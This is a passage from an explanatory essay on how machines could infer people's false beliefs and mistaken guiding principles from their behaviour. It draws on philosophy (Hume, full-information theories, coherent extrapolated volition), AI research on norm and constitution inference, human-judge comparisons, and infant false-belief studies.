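The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes about people who are in between believing and not believing, such as a driver who has read that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and would say so if asked, but keeps setting off towards it. The woman might be like this about the grocer's. With the values used earlier, she should walk there only if she thinks it more than 60 per cent likely to be open. Her walk suggests a probability above 0.6, but her answer when someone asks suggests one near zero. A program that used a compromise of 0.3 would predict that she goes to the supermarket and sounds unsure about the grocer's.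 Both predictions would be wrong. Schwitzgebel would describe what she tends to say, feel and do, without insisting that she either believes the shop is open or doesn't. A program could store those tendencies separately, but it could then no longer give a plain yes or no when asked whether she has a false belief.

Some people believe one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, which philosophers call *fragmented* belief. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs at different times, so he didn't notice the contradiction. No consistent set of probabilities could represent him as confident of all three, because if three statements cannot all be true, at least one has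 a probability of two-thirds or less.

A program can handle this by storing a separate belief for each setting. The woman might know that the grocer's shuts early on Wednesdays when she plans her week at the kitchen table, but still head there when she runs out of milk on a Wednesday afternoon. But Ying and colleagues' method allows ten beliefs about three possible states, so two settings would give 100 combinations and three would give 1,000. The program would also have to discover which settings matter to her. If it can add new settings freely, it can attribute every inconsistency to a change of setting and will never find that she has contradicted herself.

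The last difficulty is that people can believe something about a thing under one description and not under another. Gottlob Frege pointed out that someone may accept a statement about the morning star and reject the same statement about the evening star, not knowing that both are Venus. Saul Kripke's example is Pierre, who grows up in France and comes to hold a belief he would express as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and decides that "London is not pretty", not realising that London and Londres are the same city. Pierre makes no logical mistake, but an interpreter who applies Lewis's Triangle principle to his French will say that he thinks London is pretty, and one who applies it to his English will say that he doesn't.

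Suppose the woman reads in the newspaper that a shop called Marlow's now closes on Wednesdays. Marlow's is her family's grocer, but she has never learned its name. On a Wednesday, she would tell a friend not to go to Marlow's, and then walk there herself. A program with a single entry for whether the shop is open will misdescribe her beliefs whatever number it stores. It would do better to represent "Marlow's" and "the shop near my home" separately, and to allow that she could be wrong about whether they are the same shop. Her false belief is that there are two shops, so telling her again that Marlow's is closed would not help.

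### How much error to expect

An inverse planning program has to start with some probability that a person is mistaken, and charity bears on what that probability should be. In the earlier calculation, the woman's walk multiplied by five the odds that she falsely believed the shop was open. The same walk therefore leads to very different conclusions depending on the starting probability.

| Probability of a false belief before the walk | After the walk |
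|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |

Crude charity means using a row near the top for everyone. Under the principle of humanity, the row depends on what each person could have known, such as a 2 per cent chance of error if she walked past the notice and 20 per cent if she didn't. Dennett guesses that his rule about available truths covers more than 90 per cent of what a person believes, though he doubts that anyone could count. Even if everything outside the rule were false, an average belief would fall in the 10 per cent row, and the program would not infer from the walk alone that she was mistaken.

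More evidence can correct a low starting probability, but no amount can raise a probability of zero. Five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the walk would raise a starting probability of 0.1 per cent to 76 per cent.

A program can also be too charitable by treating a person's errors as independent. Suppose the woman is new in town and has looked up twenty shops in an old guidebook. If the program gives each of her beliefs a separate 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all twenty are false is one in a hundred billion billion. If it also allows a 1 per cent chance that the guidebook is so out of date that all twenty entries are wrong, that chance rises to about one in a hundred.

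Part of charity lies in what a model allows a person to be wrong about, rather than in a probability. In Baker and colleagues' model, the student can be wrong about which food truck is parked round the corner, but not about what a food truck is or where a path leads. The researchers fixed those last two points before the program observed anyone. Davidson's argument implies that they had to fix some such points, because a program that assumed nothing could not interpret a single step, but the argument doesn't determine which ones. If a real student were wrong about where a path led, the program would have to attribute the student's behaviour to chance, a mistaken belief about the trucks, or an unusual taste in food.

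## Whether a guiding principle can be mistaken, and how one could tell

The woman at the closed shop may have no false beliefs. She knows that the owner is rich and opens when he feels like it, yet following her rule still takes her to a locked door. Someone who calls the rule a mistake might mean that she adopted it because of something untrue, or that it no longer serves its original purpose. They might also mean that she would give it up if she knew more and thought it over, or that it is morally wrong whatever she thinks. A machine would need different evidence for each claim.

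### Desires that rest on an error

David Hume held that, strictly speaking, only beliefs can be mistaken. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he treats a belief as a copy of something, which it can fail to match. "Passions", which for Hume include desires, copy nothing, so they have nothing to match. His anger, he says, no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Anscombe's comparison of the detective's list with the shopper's makes much the same distinction.

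Hume allows only two ways in which a desire can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that cannot achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the judgement rather than the desire. Hume accepts that a man who makes neither mistake is not unreasonable, even if he would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

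Suppose a neighbour follows the woman's rule because he mistakenly thinks the owner is still struggling. A machine could look for that belief as it would for any other false belief, but it would also have to find out whether the rule depends on it. In Hume's example, he wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". The machine could similarly test the neighbour's rule by telling him that the owner is rich and seeing whether he keeps going to the shop.

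The result would be good evidence but not proof. Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine starts out thinking the rule is as likely to depend on this belief as not. If it does, there is an 80 per cent chance that the neighbour stops going within a month of hearing the news; if it doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent. If he stops, the probability that the rule depended on the belief rises to 89 per cent. If he carries on, it falls only to 18 per cent, because he may be slow to change. Habit can sustain a desire even after someone sees the error behind it, although Hume thought the desire would yield to reason immediately.

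### Rules that have outlived their purpose

The woman adopted her rule to keep a struggling owner in business. If that is still her reason, the rule is now a poor means to her end, which is Hume's other case. She knows the owner is rich but hasn't connected this with her rule. That is a failure of planning, like setting out without remembering that the shops close early on Wednesdays.

One wasted walk doesn't show that a rule is bad, however, because rules save people the trouble of working out each case. The values used earlier were 10 for groceries from the family shop, 6 for groceries from the supermarket and 0 for a locked door. Suppose that the time and bother of phoning ahead lowers the value of her trip by 1, and that she then goes to whichever open shop she prefers.

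| How often the grocer's is open | Always go to the grocer's | Phone first | Always go to the supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 9 | 8.6 | 6 |
| 50% of the time | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Her rule was the best of the three policies while the grocer's was reliable, even though she found the door locked one time in ten, but it is the worst now that the owner opens when he likes. To judge the rule, an observer therefore has to know how well it works over many errands and how much effort it would take her to think about each one.

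The table is also based on the assumption that she goes there for the groceries. If the rule is meant to support the owner, it has stopped working no matter how often he opens, but it may be working well if she has come to value the conversation at the counter. The observer has to know which purpose the rule serves now. This is hard to find out because people find new reasons for old rules, and she may have made her original decision years ago, before anyone was watching.

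In the 2020 announcement, Gordon reports that the MIT researchers planned to study hierarchies of goals and plans, so that machines might infer the deeper purposes behind people's goals. In such a hierarchy, "always buy from the family shop" would be a standing plan under a higher goal, and a program could check it much as it checks a route through a maze. Such rules, like rules that depend on a false belief, therefore pose no fundamentally new problem. Finding mistakes in them involves the same difficulties as finding mistaken beliefs and plans, plus an extra level of goals that nobody can see.

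### What a better-informed self would want

Many philosophers think Hume's two cases are too few, because a person can have desires that would survive any single correction but not a thorough education. They start from the idea that what is good for people depends on what they want. Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that this idea is attractive because it explains why people take an interest in their own good at all. The simplest version fails because, as Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.

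According to *full-information theories*, what is good for people is what they would want if they knew enough. Richard Brandt defended one such theory in 1979. Shemmer lists what "enough" includes: information about every life open to the person, the ability to understand it, experience of what each life is like, and skill at choosing means to ends. Someone with all of this may be very different from the original person. An uneducated labourer's informed self might have learned mathematics and long for difficult theorems, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

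In 1986, Peter Railton therefore recast the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full information and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith later gave a similar account of what people have reason to do, and argued that fully rational people would come to want the same things. On views like these, the woman's rule is mistaken if her informed self would want her to drop it.

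In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar as the aim of a very powerful AI. In his basic example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. The proposal extends this to what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and would leave options open where those wishes cannot be predicted.

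Yudkowsky also describes a mistaken guiding motive. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Someone who could read Fred's mind would see that he simply hates Steve, and that he sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Fred's volition therefore excludes the killing, by a standard he already holds. But the example depends on reading Fred's mind and predicting how it would develop, and no record of his actions would make that possible.

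In 2020, Zhi-Xuan hoped that models of people as imperfect reasoners would eventually reveal mistaken principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how that might work. A program would combine such a model with a formal theory of how people reason about values, and infer what they "would come to want" if they thought harder. The paper doesn't present a working program, and any such program would have to predict the wishes of a hypothetical person. People's behaviour shows only what they do with the knowledge they have, not what they would do with perfect knowledge, so the program could never fully check its prediction.

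The machine could check part of its inference by telling the woman some facts, giving her time and watching what she does. Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation's distance by how hard it would be to explain to the person. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance the conclusion would make no sense to her. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help a friend to stop where the friend would readily agree. If the woman says, "Oh, of course, he doesn't need my money any more", her answer supports the inference.

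The test may also produce the change it is meant to detect. If a machine spends a year educating her about retail economics, she may end up wanting what the machine expected her to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a standard of satisfying people's preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. And some changes of mind are not corrections. Someone who takes up an art form in order to learn to love it ends up with new values, but as the 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues notes, those values are no better informed than the old ones.

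### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

The objections so far concern what a machine could find out, but David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that there may be nothing to find, because no single person could be fully informed about very different lives. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an essay on LessWrong, breaks the argument down by how an adviser might learn about those lives. If the adviser only reads about a life, it misses what one can learn only by living it. If it lives all the lives in turn and remembers them, it knows too much to experience the later ones as an ordinary person would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it may judge the same life differently at different times, and it needs a further rule for combining its judgments.

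Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business, also means choosing which person to become, with that person's loves and hates. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves one's tastes as they were. Someone who compares a life of sympathy for others with a life of "resolute obtuseness" has to appreciate both, which takes sensitivity for the first and a lack of it for the second. An adviser who could switch between the two would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

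Rosati also doubts that people should listen to such an adviser. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells friends their faults. The informed adviser would need empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and so would probably advise against it. But a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals are part of what moves them. If so, a blunt person who wishes to be kinder has a reason to listen, but one who is proud of being blunt may not.

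These objections are weaker against everyday rules than they seem. Norlin observes that Rosati raises hard puzzles about a fully informed adviser but does not prove that one is impossible. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument proves too much, because it requires an adviser who never errs, and any moral theory would fail that test. A commenter on the essay adds that the theory can leave some pairs of lives unranked. The woman's informed self needs only a few facts about one shopkeeper, and nobody has to live two lives to weigh them. The objections do apply to principles that shape a whole life, such as religious ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives an extreme pair, a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief and a computer scientist who wants to know whether a random pattern in a mathematical game will die out. An observer could not tell from anything the hunter-gatherer does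 now whether an education would produce the scientist's wish.

An informed self's advice can also be unreasonable to follow. In Shemmer's example, a man's informed self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but doesn't require him to accept. The convert wants the man to convert too, yet it seems wrong to say that the man's present principles are mistaken. One could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer proposes that the adviser should recommend something only if someone the man reasonably trusts could see the justification for it. That is a useful limit on what a machine should tell people, but Shemmer concludes that the resulting theory no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by a person's good.

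Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy proposes to stop appealing to imaginary informed selves and go back to what people actually want. The philosopher David Enoch gives another reason to distrust such selves, in a passage that a commenter on Gwern's essay quotes. People make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. In the same way, if a principle is correct only because the informed self would keep it, it is unclear why the informed self should count for more than the woman as she is. Saying that the informed self is more likely to be right assumes there is something to be right about, apart from what that self would keep.

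### Principles that are wrong in themselves

Suppose a man has a rule never to buy from anyone of another religion. He has no false beliefs about the people he avoids, the rule keeps him away from them as he intends, and he would keep it after any amount of information and calm thought. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, can still say that he is mistaken about a moral fact.

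On Hume's view, one can condemn the man's rule without calling it false. He writes in the *Treatise* that actions can be "laudable or blameable; but they cannot be reasonable" or unreasonable. J. L. Mackie, a twentieth-century philosopher, agreed with the realists that moral claims are meant to state truths, but thought they are all false because there are no objective values for them to describe. A machine that applied Mackie's theory and reported every false moral claim would report "cruelty is wrong" along with the man's prejudice.

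No record of the man's behaviour could settle this dispute. Two observers might agree about every action he has taken or would take, and about his beliefs and desires, and still disagree about whether his rule is wrong. The problem therefore goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An observer who knew the man's true planner and reward function would know what he values but not whether he ought to value it, so someone would have to supply the machine with a moral standard.

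Machines can do more about consistency. The 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describes *argumentation frameworks*, in which a program receives a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It then works out which sets can stand together and answer every attack. Here are three arguments about the woman's rule:

- A: She should keep going to the family shop, because she promised the owner her custom.
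- B: The promise lapsed when the owner got rich.
- C: Promises do not lapse because the other person gets rich.

B attacks A, and B and C attack each other, so two sets of arguments survive: A with C, and B alone. If the woman accepts both A and B, the program can show her that she must give one up, but not which one unless someone adds a further argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a program should keep both sets in such cases, to avoid being dogmatic about morality. The method would help the man with the prejudice only if he also held a principle that conflicted with it.

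### Shared rules in a world of apple-pickers

A machine has to find out which principle a person follows before it can judge that principle. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents a program that infers the rules of a small simulated society. Its members collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some members are cleaners and some are farmers, and each has its own patch of land.

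The program starts with a list of 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another member's land. Others are obligations with a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The program works out how a member who wants apples would plan if a given rule were in force, and turns that plan into a probability for each action. It then applies Bayes' theorem to each possible rule separately.

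Suppose, to use invented figures, that a member without the rule about other people's land would take an apple there 80 per cent of the time, and one who follows the rule would take it 5 per cent of the time. Each time a member leaves such an apple, the odds of the rule are multiplied by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If the program starts by giving the rule a 5 per cent probability, four refusals raise that to 96 per cent, just above the 95 per cent at which it counts a rule as learned.

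In the main experiment, the program watched three experienced members who followed five rules. After 300 steps it had learned 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had learned were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55 per cent dirty, so nobody moved about when it was that dirty, and the program inferred that doing so was forbidden.

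The program also missed a real rule that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the program gave this rule a probability of only 40 per cent. It could not recognize that someone was trying to follow a rule and failing, so it made the same error as an observer who sees the woman at the locked door and concludes that she never wanted groceries.

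The program distinguishes a rule from a taste using two assumptions. The first is that members want apples, so walking past one needs explaining. The second is that the same rules apply to everyone, while desires vary. If three members with different roles all avoid the same apples, a shared rule is a better explanation than three matching tastes. But the woman's rule is her own, and with only her to observe and no prior knowledge of what she likes, the program would have little basis for determining whether she is loyal to the grocer or just likes his cheese.

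Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran the society with and without its five rules. With the rules, the members' total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up, whereas many soon dried up without them. A ban on picking apples where few were left seemed to make little difference, perhaps because nobody ate the apples it saved. In another experiment, three members who began with no firm beliefs about the rules learned from one another and came to share a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Comparing outcomes with and without a rule can show that it fails its purpose, and a machine with a good model of the woman's street could simulate how the shop would do with and without her custom. However, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, in a world they could restart, and judged the rules by a purpose they had chosen.

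### Principles written out in words

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, recover principles as plain sentences. Their data are pairs of chatbot answers, with a record of which answer a person preferred. They look for a short "constitution" c, a list of at most n principles, that allows a language model to reproduce those preferences:

choose c to maximise agreement(people's choices, the model's choices using c)

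A language model first suggests principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. It then checks, for every principle and every pair, whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither. It discards principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs and ranks the rest by how many more choices they get right than wrong. The top n become the constitution.

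In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human preferences, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. The program wrote a constitution from 65 of these pairs. With it, the model GPT-4o matched 66 per cent of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27 per cent without it. The method can therefore recover principles that conflict with the model's own default judgements, but it does not assess whether those principles are good.

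The method doesn't separate principles from tastes either. In another test, the principles to be recovered included preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Treating these as principles is fine for predicting choices, but nobody would call a preference for raspberry a mistake.

Findeis and colleagues come closest to finding mistaken principles when they search for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and tested these on about 13,000 preferences. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57 per cent of the choices it applied to in one large collection and 58 per cent in another. A preference for numbered lists agreed with 73 per cent in a third, though it applied to only 12 per cent of the pairs there. The people who made these choices would probably not defend needless length. But a researcher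 had to judge that length was a bad reason, and 57 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Findeis and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that people used these principles, and that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. Someone who picks longer answers may take length as a sign of care, or the longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted.

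### Routines as short programs

Some behaviour can be explained without a principle. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a person steps onto a crosswalk, an onlooker can predict the next few seconds from a familiar script, "wait for the green light, then go", without knowing where the person is going or why. The paper's system, ROTE, tries to recover such scripts as short computer programs.

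In ROTE, a language model reads a record of someone's actions and writes many small programs that might have produced them. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error, and divides ε evenly among the other actions. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, each wrong prediction reduces a program's weight to 0.02/0.9, or 1/45, of what it would have been if the prediction had been right. ROTE also favours shorter programs. It can replace unlikely programs with new ones, and it predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the best programs.

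Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten routines in a simple grid world, and asked 25 others to watch 20 steps of a routine and predict the next five. Overall, ROTE predicted about as well as the human watchers. It did better than them on mechanical patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but worse on a task with a clear aim, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Programs ROTE inferred from a scripted character in one grid also predicted that character's actions in a new grid, though less accurately.

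ROTE predicts actions but doesn't identify goals or beliefs. The program "on shopping days, walk to the grocer's" fits the woman equally well whether she has a principle, a habit or a taste. ROTE's preference for short programs could even hide a mistaken rule. If the owner was poor throughout the period of observation, "go to the grocer's" and "go to the grocer's while the owner is struggling" predict the same actions, so ROTE would prefer the shorter one. That program omits the condition that makes the rule sensible, so ROTE would not flag her visits as unusual once the owner is rich.

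An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose the woman moves to a town with a rich grocer on her way home and a struggling one across the square. If she follows a principle of helping struggling shops, she should cross the square. A habit of stopping at the nearest grocer's would take her to the rich one, and a taste for her old grocer's cheese would take her to whichever shop sells it. ROTE's transfer test comes nearest to this, but it tested whether the same movements would carry over, not which reason lay behind them. None of the three methods has detected a mistaken principle. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program can detect that a rule exists, and Findeis and colleagues' program can produce a written description of one, but in both cases it was people who judged a rule useless or biased.

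### Norms that people could agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each AI system follow norms that suit its role and that the people concerned could agree on. This largely gives up the attempt to find the correct values behind people's preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what people want, respecting the values behind their requests, and refusing to help them harm others.

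An assistant like this could help the woman without deciding whether her rule is mistaken. It would tell her that the shop is closed, perhaps mention that the owner is doing well, and leave her to decide about the rule. If the prejudiced man asked for help driving a shopkeeper of another religion out of business, the assistant might refuse, because people could hardly agree to live with assistants that did such things. The standard applies to the machine's conduct, so it avoids most of the question of whether a person's principles are true and does little to help answer it.

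A majority vote would not reveal the right norm either. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. They suggest that the copyright holders might still have a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would accept such a policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

People may fail to agree at all, and the paper gives three replies to this. If a system hardly affects anyone else, each person can use one that follows their own norms. If it could do serious harm, people have a strong reason to agree at least on minimum safety standards, and norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. Finally, machines could follow the norms that people *would* agree on if they bargained.

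That last reply would require a machine to predict a negotiation that never takes place, which is an old problem. Murphy mentions philosophers who question whether the decisions of imaginary negotiators bind real people, and others who think such negotiators are too detached from any actual life to decide anything. Real agreement can also go wrong. The simulated apple-pickers settled on rules that did nothing, though they had only copied one another without giving reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding kind of agreement, in which a norm must be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could *reasonably* reject. To apply that test to the man who won't buy from people of another religion, a machine would have to judge whether his objections were reasonable, and it could not infer that from his behaviour.

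## Whether human judgements of error are a good standard

Programs that infer people's goals and beliefs are hard to check because there is no definitive record of what goes on in someone's mind. Researchers usually show human judges the same behaviour and see whether the program's answers match theirs. Optimists count agreement as evidence that the program works. Pessimists reply that it shows only that the program and the judges share assumptions, which may be wrong.

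### Explaining a detour

Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at working out what others like in simple, familiar settings. They compared their model with human judges in three studies, all using maps of someone walking to a place to eat.

In the first study, 120 people learned that the walker knew the facts about the restaurants, and saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the vegetarian café. One group then saw the walker head for the café but turn off into a doughnut shop. The other group saw the walker reach the café by a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop. Participants rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The first group gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the walker gave in to temptation, and the second to the explanation that the walker was avoiding it, ahead of wanting a change or enjoying a long walk.

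In the second study, the judges did not know what the walker liked or knew, and they explained the walk in their own words. Thirty-one explained the walk to the doughnut shop and 40 explained the detour, this time with a closed noodle shop on the route. One wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds, and the judges and the model agreed on which three were most likely. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because it explains these walks only if the café is better than the doughnuts by just the right amount.

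In the third study, 50 people saw the three meals described earlier, two of doughnuts and one at the café. 54 per cent of the people inferred that the walker preferred the café, and the model gave that preference a probability of 59 per cent. The match is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If every person had been 59 per cent sure of the café, all of them would have chosen it. The margin of error was also 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. But they clearly weren't just counting meals, or nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

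### Food trucks and a rule of thumb

Baker and colleagues asked for finer judgements. Sixteen people watched 73 short animations of a student looking for lunch. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each food truck and what the student had believed about the hidden parking spot before setting out. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a walker's path. They knew which food the walker liked best and had to work out where each of three food carts stood.

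The table shows how closely four models matched the judges' average answers. A correlation of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall exactly in step with the judges', and 0 means no such relationship.

| Model | What the student likes | What the student believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
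| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule of thumb about movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model matched the judges less well on beliefs than on desires. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in the judges' answers about beliefs and 83 per cent of the variation in their answers about desires. Judgements about beliefs also depended more on small details of the layout, as the model predicted.

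The rule of thumb in the last row contains no beliefs or desires. It converts the direction the student moved into a rating, using weights that Baker and colleagues fitted to the judges' answers. It still matched the judges' ratings of belief as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that most of its predictions fell into two clumps, so it missed the finer differences between scenes. It also did much worse in the other two columns. But a researcher who had tested only beliefs in the first experiment could have wrongly concluded that the program understands them.

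Baker and colleagues made 78 animations for the first experiment but left five out of the analysis because the student's path made no sense for a rational walker. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but it removes cases where the judges might have had to decide that the student had planned badly.

### Players who lock themselves out

Alanqary and colleagues were mainly interested in bad planning. Their first experiment used the maze game with coloured gems, and they analysed the answers of 18 people who watched 16 players. In one animation, the player makes the mistake described earlier, using a key too soon and locking the red gem out of reach. The judges named the red gem as the player's goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the player would never reach it. The model produced the same inference. In an older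 model, where players make only random slips, the estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one that the player could still get without a key.

Over all 16 animations, the correlation between the model and the judges was 0.87. It was 0.86 in a second experiment, in which 27 people watched players spell words with blocks. When a player stacked "paer", the judges chose "pear", but the older model ranked "reap" higher, which takes fewer moves to reach.

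The researchers had decided what each player wanted, so these judges, unlike those of the imaginary diners, could be right or wrong. The researchers paid them according to how much probability each judge gave to the true goal. But they excluded some people for scoring too low, which makes the remaining judges look somewhat better than people in general.

The judges were worse at describing the mistakes. After each of the last two animations, Alanqary and colleagues asked them whether the player had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none. When there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent in the word game. But they correctly identified mistaken actions, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, only 20 per cent of the time. People can evidently see what someone was trying to do without being able to say what went wrong. Human judges may therefore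 be a poor standard for identifying mistakes, which is the part of the task that matters most here because a machine has to do it before it can tell people about their mistakes.

### What small children can do

If infants could use someone's false belief to work out that person's goal, the assumptions behind the inference would have to be simple enough for an infant to have, which would encourage anyone who wanted to build them into a program. Psychologists have to find out whether infants can do this by watching how they behave, so they too have to infer thoughts from behaviour, as the program would.

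*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* explains that children too young to pass the classic false-belief test about Maxi's chocolate tend to predict that the person will look where the object really is, rather than simply guessing.

*Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) reports the experiment described earlier, in which someone moves an adult's toy from one box to another, the adult then tugs at the first box, which is locked, and a child can help him. If the adult was out of the room during the move, he presumably wants the toy and is wrong about where it is, so the child should fetch it from the other box. If he watched the move, he must want the empty box open for some other reason, so the child should open it. Half the children in each age group saw each version.

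| Age | Children | Went to the toy when the adult had missed the move | Went to the empty box when the adult had seen the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 50 | 80% | 56% |
| 18 months | 50 | 72% | 84% |
| 30 months | 24 | 83% | 75% |

The 18-month-olds did better than chance in both versions. The 16-month-olds did so only when the adult had missed the move, and they could have done that by always going for the toy. The table also leaves out many infants. Eighteen of the 18-month-olds and 26 of the 16-month-olds did not help at all, and others helped only when a parent went with them.

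Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues report in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that several teams found a difference between the two versions, but did not find that children did better than chance in both. One team that moved the test to a table found no effect. It tested 41 infants in the false-belief version, compared with 25 in the original.

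Researchers also dispute what the original result means. In *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (2017), Buttelmann recounts that a critic thought the children were responding to the social situation and not to the adult's beliefs. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues noticed in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (2018) that the two versions differ in more than what the adult knows. An adult who leaves while playing with a toy probably wants it back, especially if someone has hidden it as a trick, whereas one who calmly watches others move it may have lost interest. A child could therefore guess what the adult wants without considering the adult's beliefs.

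To test this, Priewasser and colleagues added the third box, which had never held the toy. An adult who missed the move has no reason to look for the toy there, so a child who takes the adult's belief into account should help open that box. The children were between 18 months and nearly three years old, and of the 24 who went either to that box or to the toy, 18 went to the toy. This counts strongly against the original explanation, at least for these children, but it doesn't show that they had no idea of false belief.

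Experiments that measure where infants look have had similar problems. In one much-cited study, two-year-olds seemed to look ahead to the place where a mistaken person would search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this with 48 children and then with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tried with 160 toddlers and the help of two of the original researchers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to where the person was about to act even when no false belief was involved, so the test couldn't show whether they understood false beliefs. In another experiment that Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe, infants showed the supposed sign of understanding false belief even when a toy crane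 replaced the person, though adults who saw the crane did not think it had beliefs.

Some results still support the view that infants recognise mistaken beliefs. In one task, a speaker puts two objects in two boxes, someone swaps them while the speaker is away, and the speaker then points to a box and asks for what is in it. A child who understands the mistake should fetch the object from the other box. Wenzel and colleagues could not get this task to work, but *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* reports that it worked with 18-month-olds, who even changed their answer when they later learned something new about what the speaker had seen.

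*Testing the stability of theory of mind* found that infants who did better on a false-belief task at 18 months did no better on a wide range of tests in childhood. One might expect them to be ahead later on if passing such tasks showed a real understanding of false beliefs. However, a single trial with an infant is a very noisy measure, and noise alone could hide a connection.

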